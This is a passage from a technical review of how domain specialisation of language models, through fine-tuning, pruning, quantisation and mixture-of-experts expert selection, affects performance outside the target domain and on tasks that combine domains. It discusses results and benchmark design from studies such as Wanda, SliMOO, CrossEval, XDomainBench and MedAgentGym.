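The original model averaged 62.4 on seven general tests. Full fine-tuning on one domain at a time reduced this to 58.8, and full fine-tuning on all six domains together reduced it to 55.5. DES-MoE kept the average at 62.4. It also averaged 51.6 on the trained tasks, slightly above the 51.0 for separate, fully fine-tuned models. Without the selection of experts by domain, the general average fell to 55.6, so the selection seems to prevent most of the loss. Li and colleagues did not count how many answers went from right to wrong.

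DES-MoE needs a domain label for every training example, and Li and colleagues expect it to work less well when domains overlap. A question about sharing a head scan, for example, belongs to both medicine and law. Training the medical and legal experts separately prevents interference between them, but it doesn't train them to handle the same question together.

### Tests that join abilities

Nearly all of these studies test retention one subject or skill at a time, so they do not show whether a model can still combine them. MedCalc combines medicine with arithmetic, but the models were trained on that task. Their improvement shows that a model can learn a particular combination from thousands of examples, but it does not show that a model can combine fields without such practice.

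Tang and colleagues come closest to an exception, with problems that require both a correct mathematical answer and a particular format, such as writing only in lower case. Across eight pairs of models, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0% but lowered the format-following score from 50.1% to 21.3%. The paper does not report how often a response met both requirements. If the two were independent, the base models would have met both in about 20% of cases and the fine-tuned models in about 14%. When the base model rewrote the fine-tuned model's answer, the scores were 64.0% for correctness and 45.8% for format, which would give about 29% under the same assumption.

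They found an even larger loss with meal descriptions in languages other than English. Fine-tuning reduced the average error in nutrient estimates from 85.6 to 59.6, but the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

Neither these tasks nor the tests in the studies of learning rates, LoRA, replay and reinforcement learning combine knowledge from two fields. A simple first experiment would be to train the same model on medicine at two learning rates and compare the results on MMLU-CD.

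## What compression for one domain removes

A better prompt can sometimes bring out knowledge that fine-tuning has hidden, but it cannot restore an ability that depended on weights that pruning deleted. Retraining the remaining weights may recover some of that ability, but someone first has to notice the loss and supply examples.

### How calibration data decides what goes

Wanda, a common pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its inputs on the calibration data. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives inputs of about 0.2 on medical text and about 4 on legal text. It scores 0.1 with medical calibration data and 2 with legal data. An engineer who calibrates on medical text would probably delete this weight and see almost no effect on medical answers.

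In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a sample of only 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in all, to decide which of the eight billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B to keep. They set 60% of the weights to zero without retraining the model, then measured the percentage of its original score that it kept on four kinds of test. The table gives their results with SparseGPT, a pruning method that also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

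| Calibration data | General (%) | Commonsense (%) | Programming (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of all four | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Calibrating on web text, a common default, left a model that could hardly program. The commonsense scores barely changed, so a developer who tested only those would conclude that the choice of text made little difference. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) also found that the effect of calibration data depends on the task. It was large for judging the sentiment of a review and much smaller for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

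The choice of calibration data matters less when pruning is light. With 30% of the weights removed, the model kept 93.3% of its ability on average after calibration on web text and 97.9% after calibration on the equal mixture. With 60% removed, it kept 40.0% and 58.8%. Xu and colleagues did not test medicine or law. Web text probably contains more about health and law than it does computer code, so a model calibrated on it may lose less ability in those fields than it did in programming.

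### Dropping layers in TrimLLM

TrimLLM removes much larger pieces. Each of LLaMA-7B's 32 blocks has an attention layer, which relates the words of a text to one another, and a feed-forward layer, which seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Hu and colleagues can delete either layer without deleting the other.

After each pass of training, they remove each remaining layer in turn, test the model on a small sample of questions from the target domain, and put the layer back. They then permanently delete the layer whose removal did the least harm. If several layers tie, they delete the one with the largest activations, which they take as a sign that it holds little that is specific to the domain. They also run this test once before training, and train only the quarter of the layers that matter most for the domain. They stop when the model is small enough or its accuracy falls too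 far.

Choosing which layers to delete preserves more accuracy within the domain than deleting them at random. A medical model cut to half its original size by TrimLLM scored 53.1% on the medical exam questions in MedMCQA, compared with 54.6% for a fine-tuned full-size model. Deleting half the layers at random gave 35.0%. The layers that TrimLLM deleted differed from one domain to another, and most were feed-forward layers.

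Hu and colleagues then tested specialists with 40% of the original parameters in other domains. The legal specialist, trained on a collection of legal tasks called LexGLUE, scored 39.5% in law, up from the base model's 32.1%, but only 9.1% on MedMCQA, down from 22.4%. The base model's MedMCQA score was about what guessing among four options would give, so it had almost no medical knowledge to lose. The drop more likely came from unusable answers or a bias towards wrong options, as with the medical specialist's low score in law.

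Hu and colleagues name the standard software they used for testing but do not explain how it turned the model's output into an answer. Some models scored below chance even before compression, which suggests that something other than ignorance was lowering their scores. Two unmodified OPT models, an older family from Meta, scored 12.5% and 14.5% on MedMCQA. Unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 5.2% on PubMedQA, where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe. The legal specialist scored 34.5% on PubMedQA, about what guessing would give. Legal training is very unlikely to have taught the model biomedicine, but it may have taught it to answer in an acceptable form.

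The scores on everyday physics (PIQA) and school science (SciQ) are better evidence of loss, because LLaMA-7B did well on both before specialisation. PIQA questions have two options and SciQ questions have four. After the correction for lucky guesses that Harmon and colleagues use, the base model scored about 55% on PIQA, the legal specialist 25% and the medical specialist 10%. On SciQ, the corrected score fell from 86% to 64% for the legal specialist and 71% for the medical one.

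Guessing cannot explain all of these losses, and the deleted layers may not either. Each specialist had also been through many rounds of fine-tuning, which can reduce performance in other domains even without pruning. Hu and colleagues did not test a full-size fine-tuned model outside its domain, so their results do not separate the effects of pruning from those of fine-tuning.

### Keeping the experts that one domain uses

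Expert pruning makes the comparison cleaner, because engineers can do it without further training. In *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer. They took 25 questions from a domain, let the full model answer them, and scored every expert on the resulting text:

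score = sum over tokens of g × ‖e‖ × (1 − cos(h, h′))

As in UMoE, the score combines the weight the router gives the expert, g, with the size of the expert's output, ‖e‖. The last factor is one minus the cosine similarity between the model's internal representation of the token before the experts act on it, h, and the representation afterwards, h′. A token whose representation barely changes direction, with a cosine of 0.99, gets a weight of only 0.01, while a token with a cosine of 0.6 gets 0.4. An expert therefore scores highly if it contributes a lot to the tokens that the experts as a group change the most.

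Dong and colleagues kept the 128 highest-scoring experts in each layer. The table shows the pruned models' scores on mathematics (AIME 2024), programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA), operating a computer (AgentBench-OS), medicine (USMLE) and finance (FinanceIQ).

| Calibration domain | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Computer use | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
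| Same as the test | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 | 37.9 | 91.7 | 78.8 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| All six | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 34.2 | 91.2 | 58.0 |

With half its experts, a model kept almost all of its performance in any one domain, but the same model often did badly in other domains. After calibration on mathematics, its score in medicine halved.

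The results only partly support Dong and colleagues' observation that similar domains transfer better, for which they name mathematics with science, science with medicine, and programming with computer use. Calibration on science preserved 84% of the mathematics score and 82% of the medicine score, but calibration on mathematics preserved only 66% of the science score. Calibration on science also preserved 85% of the programming score, although they do not list that pair. Of the three single domains, programming preserved the most of the computer-use score, but only 39%. The breadth of the calibration questions may matter as much as the similarity of the fields, since graduate science questions require calculation as well as facts.

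Calibration on all six domains prevented most of the losses, except in finance. The finance score was 58.0, no better than after calibration on mathematics alone. When six domains share 128 places in each layer, compression can still remove most of what the model needs for one of them.

These losses are consistent with the earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 hardly got worse at programming and science when it lost only the experts specific to mathematics. That experiment kept every expert the other domains needed, whereas pruning for mathematics alone deletes every expert outside the top half for mathematics, including those that only programming or medicine uses.

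The type of text used for calibration matters as well as its subject. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.2 in mathematics after calibration on solved problems, but 29.3 after calibration on pretraining text about mathematics. With ordinary web text, it scored zero in both mathematics and programming. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports a contrasting result for another mixture-of-experts model. Calibration on web text gave 38.9% on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, and 61.7% on MMLU, while calibration on mathematics problems gave 40.8% and 58.5%.

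The type of test may explain this disagreement. MathQA and MMLU are multiple-choice, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had to write long solutions, which are unlike most web text. Results from heavier pruning also fit this explanation. With only a quarter of its experts left, chosen using medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell to 26.6 on the medical exam, while DeepSeek-V3, a related model that does not reason at length before answering, still scored 84.6. Dong and colleagues suspect that pruning damaged the reasoning model's ability to produce long text, but that its knowledge may have survived.

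### Pruning inside the experts

He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, argue that removing whole experts is too coarse, because an expert that matters little overall may contain a few internal units that matter a lot. They score each unit by how strongly small changes in its weights would affect the model's error on the calibration data, then delete the lowest-scoring half of the units and keep every expert.

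He et al. calibrated a small model, Qwen1.5-MoE, either with data that matched each test or with only 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Both versions lost the same number of units, so the difference between them is due to the calibration data.

| Calibration data | School mathematics | Knowledge | Programming | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 35.9 | 59.8 | 28.6 | 30.7 |
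| Matched to the test | 35.0 | 58.0 | 20.9 | 28.2 |
| School mathematics only | 35.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 24.2 |

In programming, the model lost 23 points after calibration on mathematics. It would have lost about 8 even with the right data, so the choice of data accounts for the other 15. For knowledge, the choice of data accounts for almost 9 of the 10 points lost. He and colleagues present these results as evidence that their method generalises, because it kept more knowledge than the methods that delete whole experts. In programming, however, one of those methods scored slightly higher, at 5.8.

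He and colleagues also did the reverse and disabled the most important units. Disabling 12 of about 1.35 million reduced the school mathematics score from 35.9% to 0.8% and the programming score from 28.6% to 10.7%, while the knowledge score fell only from 59.8% to 56.7%. The model began to repeat itself or produce garbled text. They trace this to a collapse in the model's attention to the first token, which normally keeps long answers stable. A multiple-choice answer needs only one token, so it hardly depends on this mechanism. A pruned model can therefore fail every task that requires a written answer while keeping much of its knowledge.

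### Protecting what other domains need

An early attempt to limit such losses was D-Pruner, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, designed to keep both general and domain-specific weights. It first uses web text to estimate how much general ability would suffer from the loss of each weight, which gives an importance G for every weight. It then scores the weights on medical or legal data with the loss

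L = L_next + λ × sum of G × (W′ − W)²

L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, W is a weight's current value, W′ is the value it would take after a training step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if learning the domain would change a weight that matters for general text. D-Pruner uses the loss only to rank the weights, without carrying out the training step, and then deletes the lowest-ranking half in each layer.

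In LLaMA2-7B, the penalty made a small difference. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a medical textbook, perplexity was 5.49 for the full model, 7.23 after pruning without the penalty and 6.96 with it. SparseGPT, which has no such penalty, did better at 6.39. Zhang and colleagues tested each pruned model only in its own domain, so they did not find out whether a medical model kept more of its legal knowledge.

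Zhang and colleagues compared which weights survived in each version. In some parts of the model, two versions had as few as 35% of all weights in common, and they conclude that the versions are quite different. But each version kept only half the weights, so two identical versions would share 50% and two random ones about 25%. At 35%, 70% of the weights kept in one version also survived in the other. A medical model pruned this way would still contain most of the weights kept in a legal one, although losing the other 30% could seriously harm its performance on legal tasks.

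*SliMOO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes layers from a model while trying to protect several domains at once. It first removes each layer in turn and measures how much the model's predictions change on general text, mathematics, code and knowledge questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, one feed-forward layer mattered for all four, while another mattered mainly for code. An evolutionary search then tries many combinations of layers to remove. It keeps a combination only if no other does at least as well in every domain and better in at least one, so a large gain in one domain cannot hide a loss in another.

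The table shows the average scores after removing a quarter of the layers. The single-domain rows come from searches that used only one kind of text.

| Data that guided the search | Mathematics | Programming | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 52.5 | 58.3 | 72.3 |
| Mathematics | 36.1 | 34.9 | 66.4 |
| Code | 30.9 | 38.6 | 65.7 |
| Knowledge questions | 25.5 | 27.2 | 67.5 |
| All four, pooled | 27.9 | 35.6 | 66.1 |
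| All four, scored separately (SliMOO) | 34.4 | 39.1 | 66.9 |

A search for a single domain gained very little in that domain. The mathematics search scored 1.7 points higher than SliMOO in mathematics but 4.2 points lower in programming. Pooling the data was also not enough, because an average can improve while one domain gets worse. SliMOO still lost about a third of the full model's scores in mathematics and programming. Balanced calibration can spread the loss more evenly across domains, but it can't make up for the removed layers.

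SliMOO also helped in medicine, a field outside the four. The full model scored 69.3% on MedMCQA, far above chance, which makes this test more informative than the one on LLaMA-7B. The model compressed with SliMOO scored 62.7%. Compressed with EvoPress, another search method, it scored 54.7% using general web text and 58.0% using the same mixture as SliMOO. When Li and colleagues instead removed a third of the attention and feed-forward layers, the gap between SliMOO and EvoPress with that mixture shrank to 0.1 points.

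### Translation specialists and distillation

Some specialised models remain useful across many subjects after heavy pruning. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) kept only the experts that GPT-OSS-20B used most when translating. When they removed half of all experts without retraining, the average quality score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. They chose the experts using one general set of passages as calibration data, but quality declined in much the same way on other texts, including European Union law, technical writing and song lyrics. Quality also held up in Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, which were absent from the calibration data.

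These results are evidence that a pruned model does not always fail when the subject changes. However, Martin and colleagues tested only translation, where most of the facts a model needs are in the source text. A model can translate a contract without knowing whether its terms are enforceable, but it has to know the law to answer a legal question. The pruned models may therefore have lost a great deal of knowledge that the translation tests did not measure.

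When Martin and colleagues pruned more heavily, the models often produced malformed output or reasoned in endless loops, though the translations they completed could still be good. The team repaired the models by distillation, using the original model to translate 10,000 English passages and training the pruned models on the results. With about 69% of the experts removed, this raised the quality score from 0.859 to 0.904. With 87.5% removed, the pruned model had failed on every input, but after distillation it scored 0.871.

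Martin and colleagues distilled another heavily pruned version on Egyptian Arabic and Bengali. The distilled version made fewer formatting errors than the original model, but its translations were still noticeably worse. A short round of training may restore a model's ability to complete an answer more easily than it restores the knowledge needed for a good one.

Distillation can also produce a specialist without pruning, but the student learns from the teacher only what the training prompts elicit. If the prompts are all medical, the student learns no law from the teacher and may forget the law it already knew, as happens in fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues state that distilled students lose generality in this way, but they give no measurements.

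### Whether quantisation is neutral

Quantisation deletes no weights, so it should not favour one domain by design. However, some methods can introduce a preference because they use calibration data to choose which weights to protect most. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (Soualhi, 2026) avoided this by using a 4-bit method that needs no such data. It tested small Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models on exam questions in eight languages and found that the loss from quantisation still varied by subject.

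| Subject | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 7.5 |
| Physics | 7.5 |
| Mathematics | 5.6 |
| Economics and business | about 4.8 |
| Law and psychology | about 3.7 |
| Engineering | 3.3 |

Soualhi suggests that quantisation harms multi-step reasoning more than recall, and that the engineering questions mostly test recall. Another explanation is that the models knew less about some subjects and so had less to lose. The averages cannot rule this out because they do not include the scores before quantisation. Some of the models also scored at or below chance in Hindi and Yoruba, so their scores in those languages are weak evidence of how they perform in any subject.

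Other studies support the explanation based on reasoning. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different numbers of bits per weight. Going from 16 bits to 4 lowered the model's score on MMLU from 63.4% to 61.4% and on school mathematics from 56.8% to 51.3%. With 3 bits, MMLU fell to 49.1% and mathematics to 10.2%. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern within mathematics. Accuracy hardly fell on easy problems, but on the hardest ones the loss could exceed 6 to 10 points, even in larger models.

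A general loss of precision can therefore look like a loss in particular domains, because some fields need longer chains of reasoning. A quantised hospital model might do worse at calculating a dose than at recalling a rule of law, even if it was never specialised in either. When He and colleagues stored Qwen1.5-MoE in 4 bits, its knowledge score fell from 59.8 to 50.2 and its average in mathematics from 41.9 to 11.6. They used AWQ, which relies on calibration data, so the choice of data may have contributed.

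With half of its expert units removed, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 25.4 on average after quantisation, slightly above the quantised full model's 24.2, so the losses from pruning and quantisation were not additive. He and colleagues matched the calibration data for pruning to each test, so a model pruned for one domain might not perform as well in others.

Results for quantised medical models are mixed. *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested four medical models with 70 billion parameters. On two sets of biomedical texts, the 4-bit versions performed almost as well as the originals, but two of the 8-bit versions sometimes did much worse. Because 8 bits preserve more precision than 4, the cause was probably the quantisation method rather than the amount of compression. The tests were all biomedical, so they did not measure how much a quantised medical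 model loses in law or finance.

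## Whether specialists fail on tasks that join domains

Most of the evidence on whether specialised models fail on tasks that join domains is indirect, because it comes from studies of general models. These studies can show that such tasks are hard, or that a weakness in one part limits the whole, but not that specialisation makes the tasks harder, because they do not compare a specialised model with its base model. One benchmark, on programming tasks in medicine, allows that comparison. Medical models did much worse than their base models on some of its tasks and better on others.

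### The weakest-link finding

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, built a benchmark called CrossEval to compare requests that need one capability with requests that need two. It covers seven capabilities (English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, handling long texts, and using tools such as a web browser) and seven pairs of them, such as coding with reasoning. Each capability and each pair has 100 prompts, for a total of 1,400. Experts rated three sample answers to every prompt from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o then used those rated samples as a guide to grade new answers.

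Zhong and colleagues tested 17 general models from 2024 and converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100. In 58 cases, a model's scores on two capabilities differed by more than three points. Its score on tasks that needed both was lower than either score in 38 of these cases. In the other 20, it was between the two but closer to the lower one. Claude 3 Opus, for instance, scored 74.0 in Spanish, 61.8 in image recognition and 64.1 on questions in Spanish about images. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern the "law of the weakest link".

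The test design partly explains the pattern. The test combining Spanish and reasoning used the English reasoning prompts, translated into Spanish. Reasoning was the weaker capability for 15 of the 17 models, so the combined test consisted of questions on which these models already scored lower. Their combined scores could therefore be expected to be close to their reasoning scores.

The translated prompts offer a cleaner comparison because the same questions appear with and without the second capability. Translating the reasoning prompts into Spanish lowered scores by an average of only 1.6 points across the 17 models, although Llama 3.1 8B lost more than seven. Three models, including GPT-4o, scored slightly higher on tasks that combined coding and reasoning than on either alone. They are not among the 58 cases because their separate coding and reasoning scores were too close together.

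Scores dropped sharply on other combinations. Reka Core scored 60.9 on long texts and 62.4 on coding, but 41.3 on tasks that involved long programs. Those prompts may have been harder, since Zhong and colleagues tried to match difficulty across the sets of questions but could not guarantee it.

### Changing one capability at a time

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether a change in one capability affects the combined score. They wrote instructions meant to improve one capability and gave them to Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash with every prompt. GPT-4o refined the instructions over 100 rounds, using the models' results on CrossEval.

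Instructions for image recognition raised Claude 3 Haiku's image recognition score by 3.7 points and lowered its reasoning score by 1.4. Its score on tasks that needed both skills rose by 4.6. Instructions for reasoning raised its reasoning score by 2.9 points, but lowered its image recognition score by 1.0 and its score on tasks that needed both by 3.5.

For ten of the experiment's 18 combined scores, one of the two capabilities improved while the other got worse. Nine of those ten scores moved in the same direction as the weaker capability. This resembles specialisation, in which a gain in one field can come with a loss in another. However, image recognition was the weaker capability in all ten cases, and a model that misreads a chart cannot reason correctly about it. Medical and legal knowledge do not depend on each other so directly. The experiment also used prompt instructions, which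 leave the model's weights unchanged.

### What the finding predicts for a specialist

Suppose medical training raises a model's score by 10 points in medicine and lowers it by 5 points in law. If the weaker field determines the result, the score on questions that need both fields equals the lower of the two scores. If success on the medical part is independent of success on the legal part, the score equals the product of the two. The table compares these two rules for three base models.

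| Medicine and law before (%) | Medicine and law after (%) | Combined score, weakest link (%) | Combined score, independent parts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 60 | 80 and 55 | 60 to 55 | 42 to 44 |
| 60 and 70 | 70 and 65 | 60 to 65 | 42 to 45.5 |
| 70 and 35 | 80 and 30 | 35 to 30 | 24.5 to 24 |

For the model that starts at 70% in medicine and 60% in law, the rules disagree about whether specialisation helps. In general, let m be the base model's score in medicine and l its score in law, both in per cent. The weakest-link rule predicts an improvement only if

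l > m + 5

while multiplication predicts one whenever

l > m/2 + 5

When m is 70, a legal score between 40 and 75 leads to opposite predictions. Many real models would probably score in a range like this.

The two rules make different assumptions about how often a model knows both parts of the same question. If a question needs both parts, the model cannot answer it more often than it gets the weaker part right, so the lower score is an upper limit. The model reaches that limit only if it knows the stronger part of every question whose weaker part it knows. The independence rule gives a lower figure because it assumes that knowing one part makes the model no more likely to know the other. The true result could be lower still if the model knows both parts but fails to combine them.

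CrossEval cannot show whether multiplication or the weakest-link rule is more accurate. A combined score below both separate scores fits multiplication at least as well as it fits the weakest-link rule, and CrossEval's scores are average grades rather than shares of correct answers. CrossEval also pairs skills rather than fields of knowledge. Some of its reasoning prompts are legal or scientific questions, but none of its seven pairs combines two such fields.

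### Conversations that join up to four domains

XDomainBench, the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, does join domains. It contains 8,598 conversations, or sessions, of about six questions each, covering 20 domains that include medicine, law, finance, physics and music.

Gong and colleagues converted sample questions from each domain into vectors, averaged the vectors for each domain, and grouped domains whose averages were close together. They chose 24 pairs, 10 groups of three and 8 groups of four. A language model then wrote the questions for each session to a target difficulty and mixture of domains, such as 55% mathematics and 45% physics. Later questions built on earlier ones. Three models checked the difficulty and mixture, and the system regenerated any question that missed its target by too much. Human reviewers read half of the material and found problems in 0.4% of it.

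This procedure tends to combine neighbouring fields, such as economics and finance. Medicine appears only with other sciences, and law does not appear in any combination. So no session resembles a question that needs both medicine and law, such as whether a hospital may share a patient's head scan.

The table shows the share of successful sessions on questions with a definite answer. The average covers six large general models, including the three listed.

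| Model | One domain (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) | Four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of large models | 38.7 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 28.8 | 25.2 | 26.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.5 | 31.3 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 41.8 | 31.1 | 30.7 | 37.7 |

Gong and colleagues describe a collapse that accelerates as domains are added, but on this measure nearly all of the fall comes with the second domain. On open-ended questions, the average rose from 20.8% with three domains to 27.9% with four. Their description better fits the share of the reference answer's words that a model reproduces, which fell by 3.0 points with the second domain, 3.3 with the third and 4.3 with the fourth.

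### How XDomainBench counts success

A session counts as successful if the model's answers contain, on average, at least half of the words in the reference answers. For example, if the reference answer is "activation energy", the reply "energy barrier" gets half the credit because it contains one of the two words. Extra words don't lower the score, so a model that lists activation energy, enthalpy and entropy without choosing between them gets full credit.

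This probably explains why Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023, succeeded in 74.6% of single-domain sessions while the much newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in 42.5%. On F1, which unlike the success measure penalises extra words, they scored 22.4 and 22.0. Mixtral's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from longer answers. The prompts ask for short answers, so a model can score lower on the success measure by following its instructions.

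Answer format may also affect scores on the multiple-choice questions. The average score across all models fell from 31.8% with one domain to 15.2% with four. The four-domain score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so many replies may have been in an unusable form. The paper also gives inconsistent averages for success in single-domain sessions, 40.2% in one summary and 14.3% in another, though both summaries show success falling as the number of domains rises.

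The decline looks more reliable than the comparisons between models. Gong and colleagues also had language models grade the meaning of the answers, and by that measure accuracy fell from 37.1% with one domain to 26.8% with four, a relative drop of 28%. The word-based measure fell from 31.3% to 21.9%, a relative drop of 30%.

To isolate the effect of combining domains from that of earlier mistakes in the conversation, they then compared scores on the first question of each combined session with scores on the single-domain questions it was built from. For pairs of domains, models reproduced an average of 19.6% of the reference words on the separate questions and 16.3% on the combined ones. The score fell for 18 of the 24 pairs and rose for the other six.

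The score for biology combined with medicine rose from 34.1% to 48.6%, well above the score for either field alone. If the combined questions had needed both fields, and each part had been as hard as the separate questions, the score should not have exceeded the weaker field's. The combined questions were probably easier, or needed only one of the two fields. In most other cases, tasks that combined domains were harder. The average difficulty rating at the start of a session, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 with one domain to 0.55 with four.

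XDomainBench tests only general models, so the drop it finds does not predict the effect of specialisation.

### Other tests of general models

Models also scored lower on questions that join disciplines in two benchmarks from 2026. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) used questions from biology, chemistry and materials science to test 28 models that can handle both text and images. They averaged 38.6% on 602 questions within one discipline and 32.0% on 514 questions that crossed disciplines. Accuracy was 32.7% on questions that touched three subfields, 30.5% for four and 42.1% for five, but only nine questions touched five.

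*NatureBench* (2026) gave coding agents research tasks from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals and measured how close they came to the best published results. Nine of the ten agents fell further short on tasks that joined disciplines. The median shortfall, on the benchmark's own scale, was 0.13 for the 75 tasks within one discipline and 0.21 for the 15 that joined disciplines. A few unusually hard tasks among those 15 could account for much of the difference.

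A model also has to notice that a question needs a second field. *IDRBench* (2025) tests this with research papers and finds that language models cannot reliably tell a genuine integration of two disciplines from a false one. Models built for reasoning could do worse at such tasks. Medical training could worsen this weakness if it makes a model quicker to treat every question as medical, but *IDRBench* evaluates general models, so it does not test this.

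### A direct test in medical programming

In *MedAgentGym*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) assembled 72,413 tasks that require a model to write code for medical or biological work. They tested more than 25 models on eight sets of these tasks. A model could run its code, read the error messages and try again, for up to 15 turns.

Four of the models were small medical specialists. HuatuoGPT-o1 7B and m1 are based on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and MedReason is based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The results include both base models, so these three specialists can be compared directly with the models they were made from. The fourth, MedGemma, can be compared only with the general assistant that Google made from the same pretrained Gemma 3 model.

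The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. "Patient records" is the average of three sets in which the model has to find information in hospital databases, and the last column is the average of all eight sets.

| Model | Patient records | Clinical calculation | Bioinformatics code | Biomedical data analysis | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 13.8 | 25.9 | 21.8 | 10.2 | 16.9 |
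| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 6.4 | 38.1 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 16.1 |
| m1 7B | 7.8 | 28.2 | 20.3 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 20.3 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| MedReason 8B | 9.3 | 43.3 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B (sibling) | 27.0 | 42.5 | 18.0 | 8.2 | 21.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 14.5 | 41.9 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

On patient records, every medical model solved only about half as many tasks as the general model it was compared with. The three patient-record sets contain more than 2,000 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. On clinical calculation, the three models whose true base model is in the table all improved on it, and MedReason gained almost 16 points. Three of the four specialists also did better on bioinformatics code. All four did better on data analysis, but that set has only 49 tasks, so a rise from 10% to 20% means about five more solved.

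The averages hide most of this variation. HuatuoGPT-o1's average across the eight sets barely changed, although its score on patient records halved and its score on calculation rose by 12 points. Whether a hospital would do better with the medical model depends on the kind of combined task it needs done.

Xu and colleagues suggest that training on medical questions adds knowledge but may weaken a model's ability to generalise and follow instructions. This would explain gains on calculation, which requires medical formulas, and losses on database work, which requires little medical knowledge. The pattern also fits the weakest-link idea, in which specialisation helps if the base model lacked medical knowledge but hurts if the other part of the task already limited its performance.

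Models specialised in programming, the other domain these tasks need, provide a rough check. On bioinformatics code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 10.6% of tasks, against 21.8% for the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 26.3% and 29.5%. More training in programming went with lower scores on a programming task, while most of the medical models improved on it. The models may have lacked biological knowledge more than programming skill. On patient records, the larger coding model scored 40.6% against 15.9% for its general counterpart, while the smaller one scored slightly below its counterpart.

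It is less clear what the medical models lost. They probably did not lose general programming skill, because most of them improved on the tasks that consist mainly of writing code. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini solve the record tasks, between 64% and 72% of its actions in successful attempts were requests for information about the data, whereas it made no such requests in the calculation, bioinformatics or data-analysis tasks. The medical models may therefore have become worse at gathering information step by step, or at putting each request in the structured format the system required. Either would be a loss of a general ability rather than of knowledge from another field.

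Xu and colleagues' results cannot settle whether specialists fail on tasks that join domains, because they left out ordinary medical exam questions and did not test programming on its own. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-o1 scored eight points above its base model on medical benchmarks. If the 7-billion-parameter version gained as much, its extra medical skill did not improve its overall performance on tasks that combined medicine and programming.

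The comparison has other limits. Xu and colleagues ran the reasoning models with some randomness in their answers and the ordinary instruction-following models with none, so the settings may have differed between a specialist and its base model. All the models in the table are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Programming is also an unusual domain to combine with medicine, because a program that fails returns an error message the model can use to correct itself, whereas a wrong assumption about privacy law produces no such message.

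### Whether training on the parts is enough

A model may know both fields and still fail to use them together. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) isolates this problem with abstract puzzles in which a model has to work out a rule, such as moving or copying a shape. Fine-tuning on 3,000 puzzles of one kind improved Mistral and Llama 3 models on that kind, and fine-tuning on a mixture improved them on both. But the models trained on the mixture still did badly on 100 new puzzles that combined moving and copying. If the models had become good at both operations, neither multiplication nor the weakest-link rule would predict this.

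*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reaches a similar conclusion about longer jobs. Agents that get most individual steps right, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, frequently fail the whole task. The accumulation of small error rates can account for some of these failures. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors, completes all ten in about 35% of attempts. Whole-task failures are evidence of a separate difficulty in combining skills only if they happen more often than the individual error rates predict.

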